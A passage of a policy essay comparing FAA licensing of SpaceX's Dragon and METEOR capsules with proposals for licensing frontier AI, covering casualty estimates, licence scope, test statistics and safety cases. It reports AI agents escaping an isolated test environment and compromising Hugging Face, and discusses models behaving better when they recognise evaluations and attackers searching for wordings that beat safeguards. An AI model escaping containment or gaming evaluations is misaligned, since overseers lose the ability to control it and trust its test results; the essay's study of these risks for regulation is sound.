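1. Divide the area under Dragon's orbit into bands of latitude. The chance of landing in each band is the share of time that the capsule spends over it.
2. Divide the population of each band by its surface area to get the population density.
3. Allow for the shelter that buildings provide, using information about the types of homes people live in.

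The result was about 23 expected casualties per 1,000 such events.

For an attempted return, the FAA assumed that the braking burn was certain to fail and was equally likely to do so at any moment:

1. During the first two-thirds of the burn, Dragon would still be in orbit, so a failure would lead to a random re-entry. Two-thirds of 23 is about 15 per 1,000.
2. During the last third, Dragon would no longer be in orbit. It would come down somewhere along a path from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across the United States and northern Mexico. A failure there would cause about 13 expected casualties per 1,000 events, and the FAA gave a third of this as 4.1.
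3. Together, the two parts come to about 19 per 1,000.

The agency concluded that attempting to return was 20% less risky. Its rounded totals of 19 and 23 give a reduction of about 17%. The published steps give even less, because a third of 13 is 4.3, not 4.1. Without intermediate rounding, the total is 19.7 per 1,000 and the reduction is about 14%. The FAA may have used more precise inputs than it published, but the attempt is safer by all these figures.

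These risks are much higher than the 47 in a million for the whole mission (23 per 1,000 is 23,000 in a million) because the FAA assumed that the failures had already happened. If the chance of getting into such a situation were one in a thousand, it would add only 23 in a million to the mission's risk.

The case for trying to return is much stronger than a 20% reduction suggests, because the FAA assumed that the burn would always fail. If it failed one time in ten, the failures would contribute about 2 expected casualties per 1,000 attempts, compared with 23 for a capsule left in orbit. Because the FAA's calculation already assumed failure, it also shows that trying would be no worse than staying in orbit even if whatever had cut off communications had damaged the propulsion system too.

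The calculation considered a burn that stopped early but omitted other possible errors, such as a full-length burn in the wrong direction, as happened with the Chinese capsule. Still, the comparison was a good reason to grant the waiver, and a better one than the claim that two sets of checks would protect the public.

This argument would be harder to make for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, that had lost contact with its operator. Stopping the agent may be inconvenient, and sometimes harmful if people depend on it, but it is usually safer than leaving a capsule to fall at random. The agent's check of its own condition might also be less trustworthy than Dragon's, which mainly had to establish whether the capsule had enough power and propellant.

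### The design features

In both waivers, the FAA gave weight to features of the capsule that made an accident less likely or less harmful:

- Propellant: Dragon carried more than four times what it needed for a safe return to the target area, which made it less likely to come down in a populated place.
- Parachutes: it had three main parachutes and needed only one for a gentle landing.
- Venting: it would release its remaining propellant if the re-entry went wrong, to reduce the danger of an explosion or toxic fumes.
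- Guidance: it could steer itself, without contact with the ground, to a landing site about 780 kilometres from the coast.
- Monitoring: it tracked the condition of its critical systems in real time and could react to what it found.
- Electronics: its flight computer and inertial measurement unit, which helps to work out where the capsule is, were built and tested for conditions in space.

According to the FAA's summary, SpaceX's petition on the risk limit listed twelve safety measures. Dragon could return even if it lost any two of its propulsion modules, and it could stay in orbit longer to improve its chances of a safe re-entry. Controllers could order it to vent its propellant and drain its batteries. To protect people on the ground, SpaceX had also modified the heat protection so that the capsule would burn up if it entered the atmosphere facing down.

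SpaceX had chosen these features itself, because the rules set no design standards. A list of required equipment would probably not have included a heat shield that stops protecting a capsule facing the wrong way.

It is less clear how much the features should have counted. In the lost-contact comparison, the FAA assumed that the parachutes and the venting would both fail, so these features offered protection beyond what its figures showed. For the risk limit, the FAA treated the features as an additional reason for the waiver but did not say which ones its estimate of 47 in a million already included. Any feature already included could not make the mission safer than that estimate.

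### The licence came before the waivers

The main decisions took less than three months:

- 23 September 2010: SpaceX asked for permission to let Dragon return without a command.
- 11 October: SpaceX asked for a waiver of the risk limit.
- October: the FAA approved the launch licence.
- 22 November: the FAA issued the re-entry licence, which was valid for one year.
- 30 November: the FAA granted both waivers.
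- 8 December: Dragon flew.

SpaceX submitted its petitions 46 and 28 days before its original planned launch date of 8 November. The rules required 60 days, unless the applicant had a good reason for being late. The FAA accepted that SpaceX had one, because the company had not known that it needed either waiver until the agency told it. One disadvantage of letting applicants choose their own methods is that they may find out late that they don't comply, as SpaceX did only weeks before the intended launch.

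The FAA made its final decisions in an odd order. On 22 November it licensed re-entry for a mission that exceeded the risk limit by the agency's own calculation, and it did not waive the limit until eight days later. *FAA Gives SpaceX Reentry License* (Cowing, 2010) reports that NASA's administrator, Charlie Bolden, said on the day of the licence that SpaceX could now proceed with the launch.

The FAA did not explain this sequence in either waiver, or mention that SpaceX already had a licence. The licence may have been conditional on the waivers. The FAA can attach conditions to a re-entry licence through a separate order, as it did for a later version of the capsule in *License Order Regarding Reentry Authorized by License No. RLO 20-007*. But neither the 2010 waivers nor the announcements of the licence confirm this explanation.

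Both waivers were in place before the launch, so the order of events made no difference to public safety, but it did make the decision harder to follow. News of Dragon's licence came out on 22 November. The agency published its reasons for waiving two of its rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 6 December, two days before the flight.

The Falcon 9 took off from Florida at 10:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 December, and Dragon splashed down in the Pacific at about 2 p.m. The Office of Space Commerce's *Historic First Flight of Private Space Capsule* describes SpaceX as the first company to launch a private capsule and bring it back.

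Afterwards, SpaceX described the Falcon 9 and Dragon as "now flight-proven" and the safest route to carrying crew. One flight was not enough to justify this. In 1999 the FAA had suggested that it might take 10 to 20 flights just to confirm that a new design worked as intended, and more to establish how reliable it was. The flight also could not show whether SpaceX or the FAA had estimated the risk correctly, because at either 21 or 47 in a million, the chance of a mission without casualties was better than 99.99%.

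## What a licence covers: one flight, or a model that keeps changing

The law gives the FAA authority over the launch of a launch vehicle, the re-entry of a re-entry vehicle and the running of a launch or landing site, so every licence covers something an operator does. The legal definition of that act determines which risks go into the calculation. The agency and its predecessor defined re-entry differently for METEOR and Dragon.

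### What counted as a re-entry

For METEOR, the office treated a re-entry as intentional only if controllers commanded it and the capsule came down within one orbit. It reasoned that METEOR in orbit was no more dangerous than any other payload, and that after a full orbit the fall was no longer directly connected to the command. The Department of Transportation's *Grant of Petition for Waiver of Safety Criterion* (1995) lists two kinds of failure that the office therefore left out. METEOR's safeguards might detect a fault and cancel the return, or a system needed for re-entry might not work. In both cases the capsule would stay in orbit like any other abandoned object.

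Under this definition, a capsule that often cancelled its own return would have done better against the safety criteria, because a cancelled return was left out of the calculation even though the capsule still had to come down eventually. This did little harm in METEOR's case, since the office looked at the excluded failures anyway and found the risk small.

By 2010 the law defined re-entry as a purposeful act, but the FAA's explanation of its 2000 rules was ambiguous about capsules that fall at random. SpaceX's petition forced the FAA to choose an interpretation. The FAA decided that the fall of a capsule that stopped working on reaching orbit was not a re-entry, because nobody would have tried to bring it back and the agency had no power to license such an accident. It did count a failed attempt to bring a capsule back, because the attempt was purposeful.

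So for Dragon the FAA counted a failure that the office had excluded for METEOR. This probably had a large effect on the total. In the FAA's separate calculation for a capsule that had lost contact, more than three-quarters of the expected casualties came from burns that stopped while Dragon was still in orbit. If the risk of a failed attempt was split the same way, METEOR's definition would have lowered Dragon's calculated total from 47 in a million to about 31, just over the limit, without changing the actual risk.

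The risk of the capsule failing in orbit could have mattered even more. At the FAA's rate of 23 expected casualties per 1,000 random falls with propellant still on board, a 1% chance of such a failure would add 230 expected casualties per million flights, almost five times the total the agency counted. The FAA had a sound legal reason for leaving this risk out, but people under the orbit would still have faced it.

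### Before the release

If a licence covers the release of an AI model to the public, the calculation leaves out anything the model does before then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped from an isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A licence for public release would not have applied to them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures at around the same time.

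A licence that covered only release would also have a side effect similar to METEOR's. A developer could hide a dangerous model from the regulator by using it only inside the company.

Europe already has a similar dispute over incident reports. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, perhaps partly because it is unclear which incidents must be reported.

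### Four things a regulator could license

A licence for the training run would come earliest. Developers would need permission before they started, so a regulator could require protection against theft during training. But someone has to decide which runs are large enough to need a licence. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, and an amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million.

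Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the amount of computing used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the line. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to work on a question, so some of their ability comes from computing done after training. How to count the computing used in training is also open to dispute, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include generating artificial training data, restarting a run that crashed, or running a model that goes on learning after release.

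Another difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. The FAA judged Dragon before it flew, but SpaceX had a finished capsule to show. Before a training run, a developer has only a forecast. A licence at that stage is better suited to setting security conditions than to judging whether the finished model will be safe.

Licensing the finished model gives the regulator something to test, but the model may soon change. Developers update their models, and customers can fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). In his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball expects that a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) may eventually change daily or even in real time, and may differ between users.

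Adding tools to a model can create new risks without changing its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the risks also depend on the software around a model and on whether many copies work together. They imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Together, the two could be dangerous in a way that neither is alone, and a regulator that tested them separately might miss this.

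Even the number of models may be unclear. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of its Mythos 5. If both use the same weights, a regulator would count one model if it defined a model by its weights alone, and two if its definition included the safeguards.

A regulator could handle some of these changes the way the office handled METEOR. When METEOR's landing site changed from Utah to the Atlantic, the office redid only the analysis that depended on the location. An AI licence could list the tools, users and safeguards that the safety evidence depends on. The developer would need new approval for any change that undermined the evidence, but could make a small update without it after repeating an agreed set of tests, provided the results stayed within an agreed range. Nobody could test every version of a model that learns continuously, so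 the regulator would have to approve limits on the learning process instead.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer. As an example, they suggest a law for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development in advanced general-purpose AI. They compare these companies to banks, which regulators supervise because a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Approving the product itself makes sense for drugs, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law aimed at developers could also cover stolen algorithms, sabotage by employees and models that a company uses only internally.

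Their argument is convincing about which companies a law should cover, but they leave open whether those companies should need a licence or something much lighter. Licensing only the developer would be like METEOR's operations review without the vehicle review, and could miss a dangerous model built by a careful company.

The remaining option is to license particular uses, such as diagnosing patients or deciding on loans. This takes account of the tools and the setting, but it can cover a very wide range of activities. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have applied to a company that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They also argue that users can do little about a model that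 deceives them, since it acquired that tendency in training.

The table compares the four options. Its entries are inferences from how each licence would work.

| Change | Training run | Model | Developer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Missed unless more training counts as a new run | Need a rule for when a new approval is due | Covered through the developer's procedures | Covered only if the user knows about them |
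| Fine-tuning by customers | Usually too small to count | May create a new model | Missed if the customer is a small company | Covered |
| Added tools | Missed | Covered if the licence lists the permitted tools | Covered for the developer's own tools | Covered |
| Use inside the company | Approval comes first, but before anyone can test the model | Missed if approval is due only at release | Covered | Covered only if internal uses count |
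| Published weights | Can forbid publication in advance | Can forbid publication in advance | Can forbid publication in advance | Reaches only users whom the regulator can find |

AST's licences authorise a particular operator to do a particular thing with a particular vehicle. An AI licence on this pattern would let a named developer use a specified model internally, offer it to certain customers or publish its weights, treating each as a separate act. The FAA insisted on approving a re-entry before launch, when a refusal could still keep the vehicle on the ground. For a model that might escape or be stolen, the equivalent is approval before the company starts using it. If the main danger is misuse by strangers, approval before release may be early enough.

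### What the published proposals would license

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early proposal for a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They gave three reasons why a licence for wide deployment might not be enough:

- Thieves could steal a model before its release, or an insider could leak it.
- Companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment.
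- A company might never release a model and instead sell what the model had invented.

They compared a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need, and to the US programme that registers people who handle dangerous pathogens. They left open whether the licence should cover the activity or the company. They thought licensing might be excessive for the AI systems of 2023, and would have limited it to cases with evidence of possible large-scale harm.

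A later proposal, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), would license hardware, training and deployment separately. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence at the end of the process, conditional on how the developer had trained the model. That would be simpler, but the licence would come too late if somebody had already stolen the model.

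In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes a scheme based on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. A developer planning a large enough training run would first need an authorisation that specified the model, the expected growth in its abilities, the timetable and the security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could use it. Salvador counts unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, among the main difficulties.

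Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider three points of control: training, publishing the weights, and giving customers access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The last two should be treated separately, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve weights that other people have downloaded.

By 2026 the debate had moved further towards what happens inside the companies. Ball's June essay, written shortly before Ball joined OpenAI, proposes expert private auditors for the largest developers, with the government possibly licensing the auditors. Another proposal would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI but asks who would set the criteria. Wilkins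 (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that one bill would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI and let a new department define the term. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the government's existing, unpublished framework covers.

Salvador, and Mark and Scher, borrow from the FAA's approval of aircraft, not its licensing of spacecraft. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) and the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* do cite commercial space law, but as a precedent for a moratorium on AI regulation. Both refer to the 2004 law that restricted new safety rules for commercial human spaceflight during a "learning period".

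The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 2004 restriction limited only AST's power to protect the people on board. People harmed by someone else's AI model are like people on the ground, whom AST continued to protect.

### Carpenter and Ezell on approval regulation

The most direct academic criticism of these schemes comes from Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, who ask whether frontier models could go through something like the US approval process for new drugs. By approval regulation they mean a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licence at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, and they name four areas of weak fit:

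- It is difficult to define the regulated product.
- The harms are deeply uncertain, so nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them.
- The risks may be transmissible.
- Many different actors share the work of building, adapting and using a model.

Most of these problems don't arise with spacecraft. The FAA knew which capsule would fly and who would operate it. It was unsure how likely Dragon was to fail, but it knew the danger came from a falling object with propellant on board, and the damage would be limited to where the capsule landed. By contrast, a flaw in an AI model could turn up in every product built on it, and people could copy a dangerous technique from one model to another. Only the problem of shared work has a close counterpart in spaceflight, because one company built the METEOR capsule and another was originally going to operate it.

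Uncertainty about harms is the most serious of the four for a method like the FAA's, because a regulator cannot add up expected casualties without knowing which failures to include. It can deal with a changing product by asking for new evidence, and with several companies by giving each its own duties.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation altogether. They want regulators to experiment and to learn from other forms of AI regulation, and they expect better evaluation and testing to solve some of the problems. AST's early work fits this advice fairly well, because AST had no fixed set of tests that every vehicle had to pass.

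### Incumbents, delay and models out of reach

A common objection is that licensing protects companies that are already large. Smith warns that excessive burdens could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies", and Anderljung and colleagues add that regulators who know much less than the industry may end up serving its interests. The best reply is to set a high threshold for needing a licence. Under a rule like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, a company that spends less than $1 billion a year would not need one, and a company that spends more would find the cost of applying small compared with its budget. This protects start-ups, but it doesn't help a company that has just crossed the threshold and must compete with much bigger rivals. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

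Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for most products. Ball argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Even AST's average of 93 days per application would use up most of that time. Ball also argues that developers need widespread use to find out which safeguards work. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the American limits on releases could help Chinese rivals. Mark and Scher, who support approval regulation, also worry that government procedure may be too slow.

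Licensing causes less delay when applicants know what they have to show. In June 2026, Ball complained that nobody knew the requirements of the American system, including the officials in charge, who would therefore refuse every general release. Published criteria and a deadline would help. A regulator could also approve a developer's procedures once and then check each new model only for what had changed. The FAA has moved in this direction. One licence can now cover many flights and different versions of a vehicle, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Neither remedy avoids delay when a model can do something new and dangerous, but licensing is meant to cause delay in that case.

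The objection about open weights and foreign developers is the hardest to answer. Salvador describes how American inspectors in 1937 tracked down the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine that had killed more than 100 people. Nobody could track down every copy of published weights, because anyone who has them can make more. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public.

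A government can still require a licence before a company in its own country publishes a model's weights, although it is uncertain whether American law allows this. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left little room for federal regulation. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that Congress would have to pass a new law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the speech question unsettled and would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

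A government may still have some control over foreign developers. Smith notes that many AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so licensing data centres could also restrict foreign customers that train their models there. A government could also require a licence from any company that sells access to a model within its borders. Neither measure would stop a developer that trains abroad and gives its weights away. In that case, licensing would be useful only while the licensed models were ahead of the free ones, because the lead would give people time to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same abilities.

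## How safety is shown: casualty estimates for spacecraft, safety cases for AI

A licence applicant has to show that the activity is safe enough. Reviewers put a number on the danger from METEOR and Dragon before either had flown, so the estimates came from calculation. Most of the inputs came from physics and existing records, and the rest came from expert judgement. The proportions are roughly reversed for an AI model, where most of the inputs come from expert judgement.

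### What reviewers knew about a capsule that had never flown

A new capsule falls according to the same physics as an old one, so engineers could calculate where METEOR would land and how far off it might be. Gress described two methods. The first was to work out how far an error in each system would shift the landing point, then square these distances, add them and take the square root. Independent errors of 3 and 4 kilometres therefore combine to 5 kilometres rather than 7, because they are unlikely to be at their worst together. The second was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the re-entry many times with random errors and records each landing point.

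The company also learned from the calculations what to fix. The braking motor's thrust could vary more than the designers could tolerate, so they persuaded the manufacturer to process the motor specially and weigh it precisely to determine how much propellant it held.

Reviewers also had information about the parts. The capsule was new, but its motor, a Star-13, was an existing type. They had population figures for the ground below and could map the area of possible harm. A failed capsule will come down once, somewhere under its orbit, and can hurt only people near where it lands, so the FAA could estimate the danger from a Dragon falling at random without knowing what had gone wrong.

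Well-understood physics did not guarantee that an applicant could meet a criterion. In its 1999 proposal, the FAA reported that a properly working METEOR would have landed inside its site in 997 of 1,000 cases. Normal variation in landing points therefore accounted for almost all the misses that the accuracy criterion allowed, even without counting motor failures. For its general rules, the agency proposed a requirement that was easier to demonstrate. The landing site would have to contain the "three-sigma footprint", the area where about 99.7% of normal landings would fall, and the chance of a failure would count only in the casualty estimate.

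### Where judgement came in

Some of the physics was uncertain. Gress called the analysis of METEOR's stability more of an art than a science, because even wind tunnels leave doubts about how a capsule behaves at re-entry speeds. But the probability that a new vehicle will fail depends on judgement more than any other input does.

The FAA's current advice on this is in the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft on which the FAA (2025) invited comments in August 2025. If a vehicle has flown fewer than two times, the applicant has to start from the record of other vehicles that companies developed and flew "in similar circumstances". One accepted method goes like this:

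1. Decide what makes a vehicle similar. The criteria can include its propellants and heat shield, the experience of its developer and the quality of the developer's safety programme.
2. Divide each past flight into phases and score each phase as a success, a failure or a partial failure.
3. Give each flight a weight, from 0 if it is irrelevant to 1 if it is equivalent.
4. Spread the resulting probability across the phases of the new flight and the ways in which the vehicle could fail.

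Every step is open to argument. If a booster lands and is then lost to a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns, the analyst may count each burn as half a failure and half a success. The FAA considers two early versions of the Falcon 9 different enough that flights of the older one may deserve less weight, or none. Under one past test, a developer was experienced if it had produced at least one vehicle that failed no more than 33% of the time.

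These choices can change the estimate a lot. Suppose eight flights count as similar and two of them failed, so the failure rate is one in four. If the applicant halves the weight of four flights, including both failures, the rate drops to one in six, and the expected casualties from failures drop by a third.

The FAA offers some protection against applicants choosing whichever criteria suit them. Applicants can check whether their criteria make a statistically significant difference to the record. The criteria must also make sense, and the draft gives treating every fourth flight as a separate group as an example of one that doesn't. The agency warns that a vehicle's actual reliability is typically "far lower" than its design target until the system is very mature.

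An applicant with a low-risk capsule can still avoid estimating the probability of failure, as in 1999, by assuming the worst. The draft's simplified method lists 12 ways in which a capsule's return could go wrong and divides the return into ten phases, from the start of the braking burn to landing. It then assumes that every failure that could plausibly happen in a phase does happen, which in the FAA's example comes to 23 failures in a single re-entry. No capsule could fail 23 times, and an applicant can use such a pessimistic assumption only where very few people live. If every failure had a casualty area of 10 square metres, the capsule would meet the limit of 100 in a million only where the population averaged less than about 0.43 people per square kilometre.

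### Kistler's case against the casualty estimate

In 1999 companies developing reusable launch vehicles (RLVs) disagreed about whether such estimates were worth making. COMSTAC, the committee through which the industry advises AST, collected their views in its *Final Report on RLV Licensing Approaches* (1999). One of them, Kistler, called casualty analysis "technically unsound" because engineers calculate a vehicle's theoretical reliability from tests of its components, which usually overstates how well the whole vehicle will perform.

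Kistler compared this with flight records. The commercial Delta had succeeded in 48 of 49 launches since 1980, and its longest run without a failure was 45. According to Kistler, a run of that length gives 95% confidence only that the rocket works at least 93% of the time. For the Pegasus XL, with ten successes in 13 attempts and a longest run of ten, the figure was 74%.

Kistler's method was generous to the rockets because it used the best run of each and ignored the failures. Counting every launch lowers the Delta's figure from 93% to about 91%, and the Pegasus XL's from 74% to about 50%. Ignoring a failure can be fair if the engineers have since fixed its cause, but somebody has to judge whether they have.

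Lockheed Martin replied that uncertainty did not invalidate the method, since statisticians have tools for dealing with it, and that analysts also used component tests and calculations. It added that without an objective standard, a developer "can never be quite sure" when it has done enough analysis to satisfy the FAA.

Kelly Space & Technology, another developer, thought that Kistler was comparing two different things, because reliability is only one part of expected casualties. The arithmetic supports this, since a rocket that fails in 7% of launches can still meet a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches if it causes, on average, no more than one casualty per 2,300 or so failures. That rate is plausible over the open sea, but a widely available AI model has no equivalent of an empty flight path.

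### What a run of successful tests can prove

Kistler's figures come from a formula that applies to any series of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

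The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Dividing 3 by METEOR's limit of 3 in 1,000 gives the figure of about 1,000 flights. Perfect landings on all three originally planned flights would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 63%. An operator would need about three million flights to establish a rate of one in a million from flight results alone.

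Some systems are also impractical to test in flight. Kistler pointed out that an emergency abort could strain its vehicle so badly that it would never fly again. The company preferred to connect the real flight hardware and software to a simulator and test the possible failures on the ground. This works because a flight computer runs the same program whether the emergency is real or simulated.

### The same formula applied to AI

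AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a model thousands of times for much less than the price of a rocket launch. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a crime and it refuses them all. The formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such requests would succeed. That may not be reassuring if people send a million of them, since up to 3,000 could succeed. But the developer could automate the testing and run three million tests.

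The formula holds only if the trials are independent, each has the same chance of failure, and together they resemble real use. Even an honest set of tests may not meet these conditions. If the 1,000 requests are rewordings of 20 basic ideas, the developer may have run closer to 20 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

Adversaries are a bigger problem for the assumptions. If one in 10,000 differently worded requests gets past a model's safeguards, the model has about a 90% chance of passing a test with 1,000 random requests. But an attacker who tries 30,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse or publish it. The safeguards may fail almost every time someone copies that wording. A capsule faces no comparable threat from the atmosphere, which does not adapt to weak spots in the heat shield.

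The way a model is used also changes after the tests. The companies in the COMSTAC report agreed that a flight is a test flight if the vehicle will meet loads it has not met before, or if its hardware or software has changed substantially. By that definition, a model begins a new series of test flights whenever its developer connects it to a new tool or a new group of customers finds a different use for it. Earlier results may still be relevant, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give them, as with the older Falcon 9.

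A different problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those 900 because it recognises them. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it acts in ordinary use, so a perfect score rules out a failure rate above 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 unrecognised tests would give. The tester doesn't know which tests went unrecognised, or whether any did. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, and the model might also detect a simulated emergency, which was Kistler's solution.

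Tests of dangerous abilities can also underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail to write working attack software, a result the developer counts as good news, because the prompt was poor, the time was too short or the model lacked a tool that a determined user would add. Repeating the test a thousand times with the same setup gives a good estimate of how the model performs under those conditions, but still a poor estimate of the most it could do.

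Tests are still much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. One success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it. To show that a model cannot do it, a developer must also argue that the tests were hard enough, varied enough and close enough to real use.

### Numerical limits and risk models for AI

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has set a limit for frontier models like the FAA's limit on expected casualties. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, comes close in one respect. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no maximum probability for such an event. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which a developer could read as one in a hundred or one in a million.

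Researchers have meanwhile begun to build the calculations that a numerical limit would need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method, and its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies it to computer attacks. The cybersecurity paper proceeds in six steps:

1. Select the scenarios to study.
2. Build a model of each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm it causes. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
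3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using intelligence on threats, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI model might help.
5. Estimate how a given value of the indicators would change each factor. For one scenario, cybersecurity experts did this in a Delphi study, a structured survey that usually lets experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. They also gave a range for each estimate. The researchers experimented with language models as substitute experts, to produce estimates in larger numbers.
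6. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a range of possible harm instead of a single number.

An example with invented figures shows how the factors interact. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each launch ten attacks a year, and that each attack has five steps with a 55% chance of success at each, so about 5% of attacks succeed. If each successful attack costs its victim $200,000, losses total about $10 million a year. Now suppose that AI increases the number of groups to 120, the number of attacks per group to 15 and the chance of success at each step to 60%. About 7.8% of attacks then succeed, and losses rise to about $28 million a year. The harm almost triples, although no input has grown by more than half.

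The uncertainties in the four factors also multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low (a 90% range) and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine either way, giving a range of roughly $3 million to $250 million. If the same experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything, the errors would all push the total in the same direction. The factor could then reach 81, and the range would be about $350,000 to $2.3 billion. Such shared errors are a particular worry when language models substitute for experts, because a hundred answers from one model are less independent than answers from a hundred people with different careers.

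By comparison, SpaceX's and the FAA's estimates for Dragon differed by a factor of only 2.2, yet they fell on opposite sides of the limit. The ranges in the example are so wide that almost any sensible limit would fall within them, so the estimate could not show whether a model complied.

A developer could put more trust in the ratio of harm with the model to harm without it. If the experts have overestimated the number of criminal groups, the mistake inflates both totals by the same factor and cancels out. A regulator could therefore limit the factor by which a model may increase an existing risk, though it would still have to decide how large the existing risk is. The method also helps identify which step of an attack gains most from AI, and so where defenders should concentrate.

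The method cannot estimate the risk of a scenario that nobody selected. A casualty estimate has the same gap, but it is smaller because every overlooked fault in a capsule still ends with the capsule in orbit or on the ground. An overlooked use of an AI model can cause a kind of harm that the calculation leaves out entirely.

### The parts of a safety case

When a developer can't show with a number that a system is safe, it can set out its reasons in a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes safety cases as an adaptable way of arguing that a system is safe in the setting where people will use it. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims that it can test. The nuclear industry and others have used safety cases for decades.

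The office that approved METEOR did not call its reasoning a safety case, but the parts are easy to find there:

- Claim: a re-entry by METEOR has less than a one in a million chance of hurting anybody in each of the two zones.
- Argument: a capsule that misses its site will land either nearby or along a narrow strip beyond it, and the risk is within the limit in both places.
- Evidence: calculations of the capsule's path and how it might break up, and figures for the population below.
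- Assumptions: the capsule carries nothing hazardous, its parachute does not open, and a return that takes more than one orbit does not count.

An assumption can be pessimistic, like the one about the parachute, or it can leave something out, like the one about orbits. Reviewers should check the second type most carefully, because a safety case can be logical and still omit the event that injures someone.

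The idea of using safety cases for AI spread quickly from 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since drawn up sketches and templates for them. One contains an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do enough harm to need strong safeguards. The developer designs tasks that it believes correlate closely with the abilities needed for severe harm, and if the model does badly on them, that is evidence that it lacks those abilities. A control case is an argument that safeguards will stop people from misusing a model that has those abilities.

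An inability case is simpler than one based on safeguards and, while it holds, stronger, because it does not depend on safeguards working. Its weakness is that performance on the test tasks may not correlate with the ability to help with the real crime. Failure is good evidence of inability if the tasks are easier than the crime, but a model could fail tasks that are merely different and still be useful to a criminal. An inability case also stops holding as models improve, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

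### A safety case for safeguards, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a hypothetical developer might make that argument. The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not increase the risk of a certain large-scale harm above some threshold. The developer supports it in three stages.

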